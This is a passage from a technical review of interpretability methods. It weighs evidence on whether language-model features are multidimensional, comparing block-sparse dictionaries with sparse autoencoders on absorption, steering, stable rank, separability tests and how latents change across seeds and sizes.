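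Mean absorption was 23.9% for SASA and 46.4% for Matryoshka, the best SAE. Scores varied a good deal between training runs. TopK, for example, averaged 52.7% with a standard deviation of 18 points. SASA's full absorption was 0.8% with 60 active values, 10.9% with 120 and 0.8% with 240. The score is an average over ten families, so a single badly absorbed family can add up to ten points, which might explain the jump at 120.

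The advantage also depends on the size of the dictionary and the number of active values. The next table gives mean absorption in per cent, with the best of the three SAEs in each setting:

| Atoms | Active values | First letters: SASA | First letters: best SAE | Families: SASA | Families: best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 60 | 15.9 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 43.4 |
| 12,288 | 120 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 25.5 | 49.7 |
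| 12,288 | 240 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 36.6 | 59.1 |
| 24,576 | 60 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 32.0 |
| 24,576 | 120 | 11.3 | 21.7 | 23.9 | 46.4 |
| 24,576 | 240 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 54.3 |
| 49,152 | 60 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| 49,152 | 120 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 31.5 | 49.6 |
| 49,152 | 240 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 58.1 | 58.6 |

On first letters, SASA has lower mean absorption than the best SAE in only four of the nine settings, and its lead is largest in the headline setting of 24,576 atoms and 120 active values. Its advantage is more consistent on full first-letter absorption, where it does best in eight of the nine settings. On families, SASA has the lowest mean absorption in every setting, but its lead shrinks as more values become active and practically disappears in the last row.

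That pattern suggests that what matters is how many units are active. With 120 active values, an SAE has 120 active units and SASA has 20. Absorption requires some other active unit to carry the missing content, and with few active units there are few candidates. Dalili and Mahdavi's results for several block widths, all with 12,288 atoms, make it possible to check this. Sorted by the number of active units instead of active values, mean family absorption in per cent is:

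| Active units | Three SAEs | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | – | 19.3 | 28.1 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 26.5–46.8 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| 60 | 43.4–48.1 | 51.4 | 57.4 | – |

With 30 or 60 active units, wider blocks have more absorption than narrow ones, and no block width beats the best SAE. At width six, absorption rises from 5.5% with 10 active blocks to 36.6% with 40. SASA's advantage on families therefore seems to come largely from having fewer units active at once, which would reduce absorption whether or not any feature is multidimensional. The table doesn't prove that width is useless, because the averages are noisy and wider blocks also mean fewer blocks in total.

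Even a clear improvement on these families would be hard to convert into an estimate of prevalence. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the ten by hand and included weekdays and months, the two best-known circles. They also included animals, which are probably a mixture, like dog breeds. A block that holds all the animals reduces absorption just as well as one that holds the weekday circle, so the average doesn't distinguish irreducible features from mixtures.

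### Naming the member of a family

A block for weekdays is more useful if its coordinates also identify the day. To test whether they do, Dalili and Mahdavi picked the units that best detect each family, such as weekdays, and trained a linear classifier to identify the member from those units' values. To equalize the budget, they used one SASA block of width six or up to six SAE latents. The classifier was right 86.2% of the time on held-out examples with SASA and 68.9% with BatchTopK, the best SAE.

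This is SASA's most impressive result, but it is partly explained by the rule for choosing units, which required a unit to be active on at least half of the family's examples. If an SAE has a separate latent for each day and the days are equally common, each latent is active on only a seventh of the weekday examples, so none of them qualifies. Yet six such latents would identify all seven days perfectly, because all six would be inactive only on the seventh day. The test therefore measures whether the units that detect a family also encode the member, as Dalili and Mahdavi intended, but it doesn't show that SAEs encode the member less well.

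A larger budget narrows the gap in this setting. With up to 24 atoms per family, SASA reached 94.8% and BatchTopK 86.7%. In the dictionaries with 12,288 atoms, SASA led with either budget at every sparsity tested, though its lead was only about two points with six atoms per family and 240 active values.

We'd expect high accuracy whether the block holds an irreducible circle or a separate direction for each member, since a linear classifier can read either arrangement. Six dimensions have room for seven points that are all the same distance from each other, one for each day of the week, so a classifier could identify the day perfectly from a block that contains no circle. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to look at how the points are arranged, which accuracy doesn't measure.

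### Automatic explanations

SASA scored lower than the SAEs on interpretability. As in Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, the score measures how well a language model's description of a unit predicts where else the unit will be active. Dalili and Mahdavi sampled 1,000 units from each dictionary, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and measured a block's activity by the size of its contribution. The predictions were right 83.2% of the time for SASA, 86.3% for TopK, 87.7% for BatchTopK and 88.4% for Matryoshka.

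SASA trails by at least 3.1 points, which is probably more than the noise in the scoring. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated this kind of evaluation five times on one published SAE and estimated that two single scores must differ by about 1.6 points for the difference to be reliable. However, Dalili and Mahdavi's three seeds for this measure repeat only the evaluation, so their reported spread leaves out variation between training runs. In the audit, that variation was large enough to hide the differences between four versions of a Matryoshka SAE.

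Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block is harder to describe because it combines several related values under one label. That is plausible for a block that mixes days, months, years and seasons, like one they found in GPT-2, but less convincing for a block with a single clean feature. The description "names of weekdays" is easy to write and predicts very well when a weekday block will be active, even though it doesn't specify the day. A block that merged unrelated features would be much harder to describe. Such merging would therefore explain the lower score at least as well as true multidimensional features would.

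One advantage of this score for estimating prevalence is that it comes from a broad sample of units rather than from concepts picked because they looked promising. A tester could add a second step on the same sample, asking the language model to describe how passages from different parts of a block's space differ. A high score on that step would show that position within the block is meaningful, but not that the block is irreducible, since positions in a block of animals are meaningful too.

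### Mistral 7B with unequal budgets

The comparison on Mistral 7B looks better for SASA, but it matches almost nothing. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 8 and compared it with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had published:

| | Published SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Active values | 285 | 80 |
| Preserved prediction quality | 94.1% | 95.1% |
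| Variance explained | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Mean first-letter absorption | 66.1% | 25.9% |
| Full first-letter absorption | 17.0% | 4.4% |

SASA reconstructs better than the SAE with half the atoms, half the training data and less than a third of the active values. If blocks were the only difference between the two dictionaries, this would be strong evidence that Mistral's features come in groups, because in principle an SAE with equal resources should never do worse.

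But the published SAE is an older design, with an L1 penalty that shrinks every latent value. On GPT-2, a published SAE of the same older kind, with 24,576 latents and 60 active, preserved 98.0% of prediction quality. Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAE preserved 99.2% with half as many latents and the same number active. Changing the training method was thus associated with a 1.2-point gain without any blocks, slightly more than SASA's 1.0-point lead on Mistral.

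The difference in absorption has a similar problem. On GPT-2, BatchTopK's mean first-letter absorption rose from 9.1% to 32.4% as the number of active values increased from 60 to 240. An SAE with 285 active latents may have high absorption largely because so many latents are active. The missing baseline is a TopK or BatchTopK SAE for Mistral with 32,768 latents, 80 of them active, trained on the same 500 million tokens.

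### Steering months and weekdays

A dictionary can describe activations well with units that the model doesn't use. Dalili and Mahdavi tested for this by changing Mistral's activations and measuring the effect on its predictions. They chose the block whose activity best separates month names from ordinary tokens, and another for weekdays. Each prompt repeats a sentence, like the earlier example about a class on Monday, and stops just before the name would appear again. They intervened at the first mention of the name and measured the total probability of all month names, or all weekday names, as the next word.

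Removing the part of the activation inside the block's eight-dimensional subspace cut the probability of a month from 86.1% to 40.9%, similar to the fall for weekdays described earlier. The controls had almost no effect. Removing the subspace of the second-best month block left the probability at 85.9%, removing the weekday block's left it at 84.7%, and removing a random eight-dimensional subspace left it at 86.1%. Subtracting a random vector as long as the part removed also made no difference, so the size of the change doesn't explain the fall. The block therefore contains something Mistral uses to predict months, but not everything, since the probability stayed above 40%.

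For the reverse test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added a vector from the block:

| | No steering | Chosen block | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, normal strength | 5.6% | 34.6% | 8.3% |
| Months, double strength | 5.6% | 78.7% | 7.2% |
| Weekdays, normal strength | 5.0% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Weekdays, double strength | 5.0% | 80.1% | 11.3% |

The controls were vectors of the same length from the second-best block, the other concept's block and a random direction. The effect partly overrides the wording. With the month vector at double strength, Mistral gave month names a total probability of 56.8% after sentences written for weekdays.

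These experiments are well controlled and make it hard to dismiss the blocks as artefacts of training, but they are much weaker evidence about dimension. The vector that Dalili and Mahdavi added is the average of the block's contributions over many months, so it is a single direction. An SAE latent for "month names" might have the same effect, and they didn't test one. The removal experiment removes all eight dimensions, without a comparison that removes only the strongest. Both experiments measure the total probability of the family, so neither shows whether the position inside the block determines *which* month the model predicts.

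A better test would keep the block active and move the activation from January's position to February's. If the prediction changed to February, the model's output would depend on the position. Even then, the block might hold 12 separate states. To find out, the tester would have to move the activation gradually between them, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays.

### Other comparisons from 2026

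No other comparison on a language model from 2026 appears to match budgets as closely. The strongest statement about prevalence comes from Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, who conclude that multidimensional geometry is highly prevalent in language models. Each latent in their method is a quadratic function of the activation:

z = xᵀWx

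W is a symmetric matrix, and its rank is the number of dimensions the latent responds to. A rank-one latent measures how far the activation extends along one line, ignoring the sign. A rank-two latent can respond to a whole circle. The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the matrix of products of every pair of entries in x, rather than x itself.

Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model, each with 8,192 latents. The first allows only rank-one latents, the "composite" version builds each latent from about 16 rank-one pieces on average, and the third does not limit rank. Error fell as the latents had more freedom, and the three versions ranked in the same order on the other small models they tried. In the composite version, five dimensions were enough to describe most latents well. They report that much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail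 of latents that need more dimensions.

The lower error isn't good evidence for multidimensional features, because a composite latent has more adjustable parts than a latent of rank one. The comparison matches the number of units, which favours the larger units whatever the features are like. Reconstructing xxᵀ adds a problem of its own. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features that are each a single direction, x = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. Then

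xxᵀ = f₁²a₁a₁ᵀ + f₂²a₂a₂ᵀ + f₁f₂(a₁a₂ᵀ + a₂a₁ᵀ)

The last term has rank two, so an autoencoder that has to reproduce it can benefit from rank-two latents even if every feature in the network is one-dimensional, especially if the two features often occur together.

The measured ranks also depend heavily on the chosen limit. When the researchers set no limit, most latents used nearly all the available dimensions, and when they set one, most used only a few. Dooms and colleagues included a TopK SAE with 32 active latents and converted its error to the same scale, but the number of active quadratic latents isn't fixed, so the comparison doesn't match the number of active values. The main runs used about 8 million training tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in the GPT-2 comparison.

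Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analyzers also lacks a matched SAE baseline. Their tests of where a model stores information do include one useful control, a single factor analysis of the whole space with as many directions as one region of the mixture. Comparing the mixture with this control separates the benefit of having many regions from the benefit of modelling noise, but doesn't show whether each region needs several dimensions.

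Unsuccessful attempts are also less likely to be published. Soon after publishing the weekday circle, Engels worked for a few months with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann on SAEs that would find multidimensional features directly. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* reports that none of the results were compelling and that the team let the project lapse without publishing them. The account appeared only because other researchers had started asking about the same idea. If other teams have left similar results unpublished, the published comparisons overstate how well blocks work.

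## Testing whether a multidimensional block is one feature

Measures of rank can show how many dimensions a block uses, but a block that uses several dimensions can still hold several unrelated features. Counting irreducible features therefore also requires testing whether some rotation splits each block's contents into parts that are independent or that never occur together.

### Stable rank and the DINOv3 estimate

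To compute a block's stable rank, take its contributions on every activation where it is active, subtract their average, and measure the variance along each principal component, from the largest, λ₁, to the smallest, λ_b. Then

stable rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_b) / λ₁

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and b if the block varies equally in all its directions.

The conclusion that most visual concepts are multidimensional is based on this measure. Its mean in DINOv3 settled between two and four, even in blocks of width 16. In their plain-language account, Fel and colleagues say that a block's value rarely exceeds four. They find this unsurprising because pictures are projections of a three-dimensional world, but they don't consider it a final answer.

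These figures limit how many blocks could be one-dimensional. If no block had a stable rank above four and the mean were three, at most a third of the blocks could have a stable rank of one. With a mean of two, up to two thirds could. Most DINOv3 blocks therefore plausibly use more than one direction, but the share depends on the mean.

Two details of the calculation can change the result. First, the appendix by Fel and colleagues applies a matrix formula to the covariance of a block's coordinates. Read literally, this formula squares each variance before adding, which gives (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)/λ₁². The result is never larger than that of the formula above, so a value of three would be stronger evidence of several dimensions. Second, the appendix uses coordinates instead of contributions. Suppose a block has two unit-length atoms 10 degrees apart and its two coordinates vary independently and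 equally. The coordinates have a stable rank of 2, but the contributions lie almost on a line and have a stable rank of 1.01. Grassmannian blocks avoid this problem because their atoms are at right angles. For other blocks, the test should use the contributions.

We can't tell whether a block is one feature from its stable rank, even if we calculate it carefully. Points spread evenly around a circle have a stable rank of 2, but so do two independent features of equal variance. Three equally common dog breeds that never occur together also have a stable rank of 2, because their three points form a triangle in a plane.

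Stable rank can also miss irreducible features. In GPT-2's weekday cluster, for example, intensity varies more than the day does. If intensity had a variance of 4 and each of the circle's two directions had a variance of 1, the stable rank would be 6/4, or 1.5. Keeping only blocks with a stable rank of at least 2 would exclude this one.

### One angle in several planes

The curve-orientation block in InceptionV1 shows how a single quantity can produce a high rank. Fel and colleagues split its contribution at orientation θ into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn:

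m(θ) = r₁(cos θ, sin θ) + r₂(cos 2θ, sin 2θ) + r₃(cos 3θ, sin 3θ) + …

Each bracket gives a position in a separate plane, and each r is a size. The first three waves, or harmonics, carry 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If each plane splits its share evenly between two directions, the strongest direction has 29.5% and the stable rank is 100/29.5, or about 3.4. The squared version gives about 2.3. The signal entering the block is spread more widely, with 43.6% in the first harmonic and a stable rank of about 4.6, so the dictionary changes the measured rank of the feature it represents.

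All these coordinates depend on one angle. The position in the first plane determines the positions in the others, so this is one feature that occupies at least six dimensions. Yet the coordinates are uncorrelated. For example, the product of cos θ and cos 2θ averages to zero over a full turn. Any measure based on variances and correlations therefore treats the coordinates as unrelated.

Testing each block separately can lead to overcounting. If one feature has three harmonics, a dictionary with blocks of width two might put each harmonic in its own block. Each block would contain a circle and pass a test for irreducibility, so the tester would count three features instead of one. To prevent this, the tester has to check for dependence between blocks as well as within them.

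Fel and colleagues studied a three-dimensional block for brightness in DINOv3 by rendering twelve objects under a simulated sun, which they moved around and above the objects. The length of the block's coordinate vector followed the measured brightness at every height of the sun. Since brightness is a single quantity and the length alone tracks it, a tester would need to know what the vector's direction adds before calling the block a multidimensional feature.

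### Measuring separability and mixture

To measure how close a feature comes to being separable, Engels and colleagues use the *separability index*, the smallest amount of information that its two parts u and v share under any rotation, shift and cut:

S = min I(u; v)

I is mutual information, which is zero if u and v are independent. A low S therefore means that the feature can be separated. For a cloud of points in a plane, they calculate it as follows:

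1. Centre the cloud and rescale it to a standard size.
2. Rotate it to one of 1,000 angles.
3. Lay a 40-by-40 grid over it and count the points in each cell.
4. Use the counts to estimate how much the horizontal position reveals about the vertical one.
5. Repeat for the other angles and keep the lowest value.

The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band:

M = max P(|w·f + c| < ε √E[(w·f + c)²])

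Here f is a point's position, w and c set the band's angle and position, and ε is 0.1. The square root makes the band's width proportional to the typical distance of points from its centre line. In more than two dimensions, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface. A high M means that many points barely vary in some direction, as happens when part of a supposed feature is absent. Engels and colleagues search for the best band by gradient descent.

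Both indices are needed, as some simple shapes show. The values in this table follow from the formulas, for shapes without noise:

| Shape | Stable rank | Least shared information | Points in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled circle | 2 | High | 22% |
| Twelve equally common points on a circle | 2 | High | 25% |
| Seven equally common points on a circle | 2 | High | 29% |
| Three dog breeds that never occur together | 2 | High | 67% |
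| Two independent bell curves | 2 | None | 8% |

The separability index identifies the independent bell curves, and the mixture index identifies the dog breeds. But even a perfect circle has 22% of its points in the band, because a band along the circle's edge covers a fairly long arc. Ranking by the mixture index alone would therefore make the two bell curves better candidates than the circle.

A continuous circle and seven tight clusters also differ only slightly in the share of points that fall in the band. Engels and colleagues describe one artificial cloud with 18% of its points in the band as unlikely to be a mixture, and another with 26% as likely to be one. Seven tight weekday clusters would have more than 26%. Whether the weekday circle, the best-known example, is classed as a mixture could therefore depend on a difference of a few percentage points.

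The result also depends on how the tester combines the indices. Engels and colleagues ranked GPT-2's clusters by the product of S and 1 − M, which put the months 28th. They also sorted the clusters separately by each index and gave each cluster the better of its two positions. This moved the months to 105th, while days and years stayed near the top, at 8th and 12th. A cut-off just low enough to include the months would accept 28 clusters under the first rule and 105 under the second.

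### Rare blocks, strong inputs and wider blocks

A block that is rarely active can look irreducible by chance. With 1,000 points on a grid of 1,600 cells, most cells hold one point or none, and two independent, normally distributed variables would appear to share more than half a bit of information. Engels and colleagues treat only values below half a bit as small. With 10,000 points, the error falls to about 0.1 bits, but collecting that many for a feature active on one token in 10,000 takes 100 million tokens. To correct for the error, the tester can shuffle the values of v among the tokens, which destroys any real dependence, and recompute the index. Only the amount by which the original index exceeds the shuffled one is evidence that the block is irreducible.

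Intensity can also create dependence between unrelated features. Suppose two independent coordinates are both multiplied by 1 in some texts and by 3 in others. A large value of one then suggests that the multiplier is 3, so the other is likely to be large too. Dividing each point by its own length would strengthen the dependence, because it would put every point on a circle. Dividing by the length of the whole activation is safer, since the block usually contributes only a small part of that length.

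The published procedure also tests only two dimensions at a time. Engels and colleagues scored each cluster on several pairs of neighbouring principal components and averaged the results, which can misclassify a merged block. If a four-dimensional block holds a circle for weekdays and an independent circle for months, the planes containing the circles score well even though the whole block is separable. The tester therefore has to search for the best way to split the whole block. A rotation in six dimensions has 15 adjustable angles, far too many for a grid search. Independent component analysis, a standard method for finding rotations that make coordinates as independent as possible, could provide a starting point.

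A full check of a dictionary would then have five steps:

1. Collect each block's contributions, and drop directions with a negligible share of the variance.
2. Find the rotation and cut with the least shared information, and compare this with the shuffled value.
3. Find the band that contains the most points, and compare its share with known shapes of the same dimension.
4. If either search finds a split, separate the parts and test each one again.
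5. Look for dependence between the parts of different blocks, and join those that describe the same quantity.

The last two steps turn a list of blocks into a list of features. Without them, the tester would either count a merged block as one irreducible feature or discard it along with any irreducible features inside it. The tester should set the cut-offs for these steps by running the same check on artificial data, where the right answers are known.

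### A likely mixture in GPT-2

Block 1473 of the SASA dictionary for GPT-2 is a good candidate for step 4. Dalili and Mahdavi found that it responds to days, months, years and seasons. When they plotted its six coordinates with principal component analysis, the four categories occupied separate regions. They present this as a way for one block to cover related concepts while keeping them distinct.

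Dalili and Mahdavi chose the block in a way that makes merging more likely. They put many different time words into sentence templates, then ranked the blocks by how well they separated time words from other tokens. A block that holds only weekdays would miss the months, years and seasons, so this ranking favours a block that combines all of these. The five strongest examples they list for block 1473 are all weekdays.

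Dalili and Mahdavi also show the months arranged in a circle within the block, but this is weak evidence. They averaged the block's coordinates for each month, then fitted a linear map from the twelve averages to evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With six coordinates and only twelve points, the map would explain about half of the variation in the targets even if the averages were random. The seasons add no further evidence, because each season's position in the plot is the average of its months' positions. It would be more informative to report how much better the months fit the circle than random averages would, or to fit the map on some months and predict the positions of the rest.

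The block is a mixture only if some tokens lie in fewer dimensions than the block as a whole, so separate regions alone don't make it one. For example, days might vary in one plane and months in another, with the month coordinates constant whenever the token is a day. But if months and seasons share a single plane that represents the time of year, they belong to one feature.

To decide between these cases, a tester could find the principal components separately for days, months, years and seasons, and measure the angles between their subspaces. Nearly perpendicular subspaces would suggest separate features, while a plane shared by months and seasons would suggest a single feature. The tester could also check whether the categories ever occur together. In "March 3, 1997", for example, the activation at "1997" might still represent the month. If the block represents the month and year at once,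 they aren't mutually exclusive, and the separability index becomes the relevant test.

If block 1473 does split, it should still contribute to the count, possibly as three features. Engels and colleagues found separate circles for days, months and years in the same layer of GPT-2, and the three planes containing those circles would exactly fill a block of width six.

Dalili and Mahdavi show two other blocks with the same pattern. One in Mistral 7B places cities and countries in separate regions, and one in GPT-2 separates sports, championships and awards. Another block in Mistral is a better candidate for a single feature, because its averages for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order. But averages don't show how individual tokens are spread, so this ring could be continuous or consist of twelve clusters.

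### What interventions add

The indices measure how a block's values are distributed, but not whether the model uses them together. Engels and colleagues note that their definition is purely statistical. Their calendar arithmetic experiments provide some of the missing evidence.

For each of the 49 weekday questions, the researchers replaced the day's position on the circle with that of each of the six other days. They then compared the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that matched the new day. The replacement had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect faded after about layer 15 because the model had by then copied the day to the last token of the question.

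Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to evenly spaced points on a circle. With only seven days, such a map might produce a rough circle from almost any arrangement. However, they repeated the intervention at layer 8 of Mistral 7B with the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents. A map within a single plane can stretch or rotate the points but can't rearrange them into a circle. The average score difference was −2.01 for the SAE plane and −2.58 for the fitted plane, where more negative values mean a stronger shift to the new answer. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the fitted plane gave 0.03. This is good evidence that the plane belongs to the model and isn't a product of the fitting.

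They also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle, so the answers divided the plane into wedges. From this, they conclude that Mistral treats the circle as a multidimensional representation. The result shows that neither coordinate is enough by itself, but not that the model uses a continuous angle. If the model had one direction for each day and chose the best match, the plane would divide into the same wedges. Gupta and colleagues ran a more informative test in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation gradually from one day to the next, and the model's behaviour changed in jumps.

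Engels and colleagues describe an alternative definition of irreducibility based on interventions. Take activations x and x′ from two prompts, and replace x with

(I − P)x + Px′

where P projects onto a subspace. If this always gives the answer for the second prompt, the subspace holds everything the model needs for the task. The feature is multidimensional if the smallest such subspace has more than one dimension. It is reducible if the subspace divides into perpendicular parts that the rest of the model can process separately, with the results added afterwards, without changing the answer.

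A simple version of this test would change u alone, v alone, and then both. On a weekday circle that runs clockwise, moving right goes forward through the week near the top and backward near the bottom. The effect of u therefore depends on v, so the effect of changing both isn't the sum of the separate effects. If u and v were unrelated features read by separate parts of the model, the combined effect should be much closer to that sum.

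Engels and colleagues didn't make the intervention-based definition their main one because it needs a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. It can also disagree with the statistical definition. Latitude and longitude may be independent in the data, in which case the statistical definition would count two features, but a model that estimates distances between towns has to use both. The harmonics of the curve block depend completely on each other, so the statistical definition would count one feature. But some InceptionV1 neurons respond to curves in a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, and according to Fel and colleagues, these neurons read only the second harmonic. A test based on them might count that harmonic separately. A prevalence estimate should use the statistical definition throughout and report the interventions as a separate check on a sample of blocks.

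### How subspace interventions can mislead

Changing a subspace can alter the output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Monday and −1 for Tuesday, but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects later layers, but is zero for both days. Replacing Monday's position along the diagonal between the two axes with Tuesday's moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). This changes the second coordinate, and therefore the output. The diagonal seems to represent the day, although the model never uses it to tell the days apart.

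Random subspaces of the same size wouldn't reveal this error, because few of them would combine the two coordinates in the same way. A better check is to compare the change made by the intervention with the natural difference between the days. In this example, the intervention moved the activation by (−1, −1), while the real difference is (−2, 0). Engels and colleagues' method is partly protected from this error because they worked within the strongest principal components, where the activations vary naturally. A trained block may include weak directions, so a tester should repeat the intervention with only its strongest ones.

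Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the plane with its average. This stops other copies of the day from interfering, but it also produces activations that would never occur in normal use. The experiment therefore shows that the plane is *sufficient* to control the answer under these conditions, not that the model relies on it when the other copies are intact. Removing only the plane tests whether it is necessary, but a backup copy can hide its role. Using both tests is safer than using either alone.

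Even an intervention that clearly works may not show that a block is one feature. Fel and colleagues trained blocks on SDXL, a model that generates images from text, and moved through the space inside each block. Moving through one block produced hats whose brim angle, crown shape and orientation changed gradually. This shows that position inside a block affects the output, which Dalili and Mahdavi's steering of months and weekdays did not show. But brim angle and orientation could easily be separate properties, like latitude and longitude. We'd expect gradual changes from several independent features as well as from one irreducible feature. To distinguish these cases, the tester would have to measure how each property responds to each coordinate.

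### Block ranks in language models

No one appears to have published the distribution of stable ranks for a block-sparse dictionary trained on a language model. Dalili and Mahdavi report effective ranks only for artificial data. A similar calculation on their GPT-2 and Mistral 7B dictionaries would be easy and would at least show how many blocks are nearly one-dimensional.

The closest published figures for language describe whole families of concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi found that 14 principal components accounted for 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations for prompts containing time words, and 33 did so for place names. These counts are too high to be the dimensions of single features, since each family contains many concepts and the sentences around the words also vary. The results show that related words occupy a small part of the 768-dimensional space, which would also be true if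 every concept had its own direction.

The DINOv3 estimate can't fill this gap, because its explanation, that pictures show a three-dimensional world, has no obvious counterpart in text. Fel and colleagues doubt that block sparsity suits language. They expect that concepts which are nested, overlap or unfold over time will need a different kind of unit. If they are right, the ranks of blocks in a language model would partly reflect how badly the blocks fit, and a high average rank would be even weaker evidence for irreducible features than it is in DINOv3.

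## Checking the result across sizes, seeds and datasets

If features exist whether or not a dictionary finds them, retraining the dictionary shouldn't change the share that are irreducible. Standard SAEs give reason to doubt that the measured share will be this stable. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights (their *seed*) can learn noticeably different latents, and so can two SAEs of different sizes.

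### How much SAE latents change

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and paired their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these had excellent descriptions, so even an interpretable latent may not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs with different seeds might split an irreducible feature into different directions, but they didn't test this.

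Changing the size causes a different problem, because a smaller SAE can miss some information altogether. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a unique, complete list of units that cannot be broken down further. They moved latents between GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, and adding latents of this kind to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction.

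Larger SAEs also combined concepts that smaller ones kept apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first, using 2,304 "meta-latents" with about four active per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are far from exact. Still, they show how SAE size could distort a prevalence figure. A small SAE might use six latents for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one uses one for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square". The count of one-dimensional features would rise from six to nine, and the multidimensional share would fall, even though the network had not changed.

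### What unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed study since then, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. For each latent in one SAE, they checked how many of the other SAEs had a matching decoder direction at the 0.7 threshold. About half the latents had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth had a match in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much data (10 billion tokens) still left about 8% unstable.

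The unstable latents matter less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them barely changed GPT-2's predictions. Many of their descriptions are about spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". But their directions in one SAE lie largely in the same subspace as those in another, so they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different directions within a shared region.

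The shared region is much too large to be one feature, although the result resembles tiling. The effective rank of the unstable directions was 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of a typical vector's squared length, so agreement at this scale is much weaker evidence than two seeds finding the same plane.

Their artificial test uses 100 one-dimensional features in a 32-dimensional space. 20 of the features lie in a common plane, and each activation is the sum of eight features. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A stable subspace with unstable latents inside it therefore doesn't prove that a feature is irreducible, because many one-dimensional features crowded into a plane can produce the same result.

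The 25% is also oddly low. At a threshold of about 45 degrees, a few latents spread around a plane would match any direction in it. Unless this test used a stricter threshold, many of the latents probably pointed partly out of the plane, which would mean the SAEs recovered even the plane imperfectly.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. With a similar number of active latents, SAEs with an L1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable latents, though they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. This is some evidence against tiling as the main cause of instability, because the proven incentive to tile comes from the L1 penalty. But the ReLU encoders in those SAEs are bad at tiling features whose strength varies, so TopK SAEs may tile more.

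### The case for single directions

Peng and colleagues interpret the same instability as a sign that most SAEs are too small or too sparse. Their theory starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, the postulate that every activation is an exact sum of single directions. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are non-zero for any text. The directions must also satisfy a condition that keeps different codes from producing the same activation. For any list of numbers v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

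‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where A is the matrix of directions and γ is a fixed positive number. In plain words, no combination of up to 2K directions may cancel out, or come close to it.

The uniqueness theorem adds the assumption that every set of K features occurs together somewhere, with enough variety in their strengths. The activations then have essentially only one economical description. No exact dictionary that meets the same condition can use fewer than K active atoms, and any with fewer atoms in total must sometimes use at least 2K. The co-occurrence assumption is strong for text, where "Potatoes" never occurs without "Food".

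The recovery principle is the earlier result that a small dictionary recovers the most common features. With a suitable number of active latents, larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. If feature frequency falls as the inverse square of rank, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many features. The theory therefore predicts that many latents will recur, but not what percentage.

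Tests of this prediction on two embedding models produced the matching rates given earlier, about 70% across sizes and 26% to 59% across datasets. Those tests compared the latents' directions, but Peng and colleagues also compared which texts activated each latent. By that measure, 60% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAE persisted in every larger SAE for Gemini Embedding 2, and 66% did for Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

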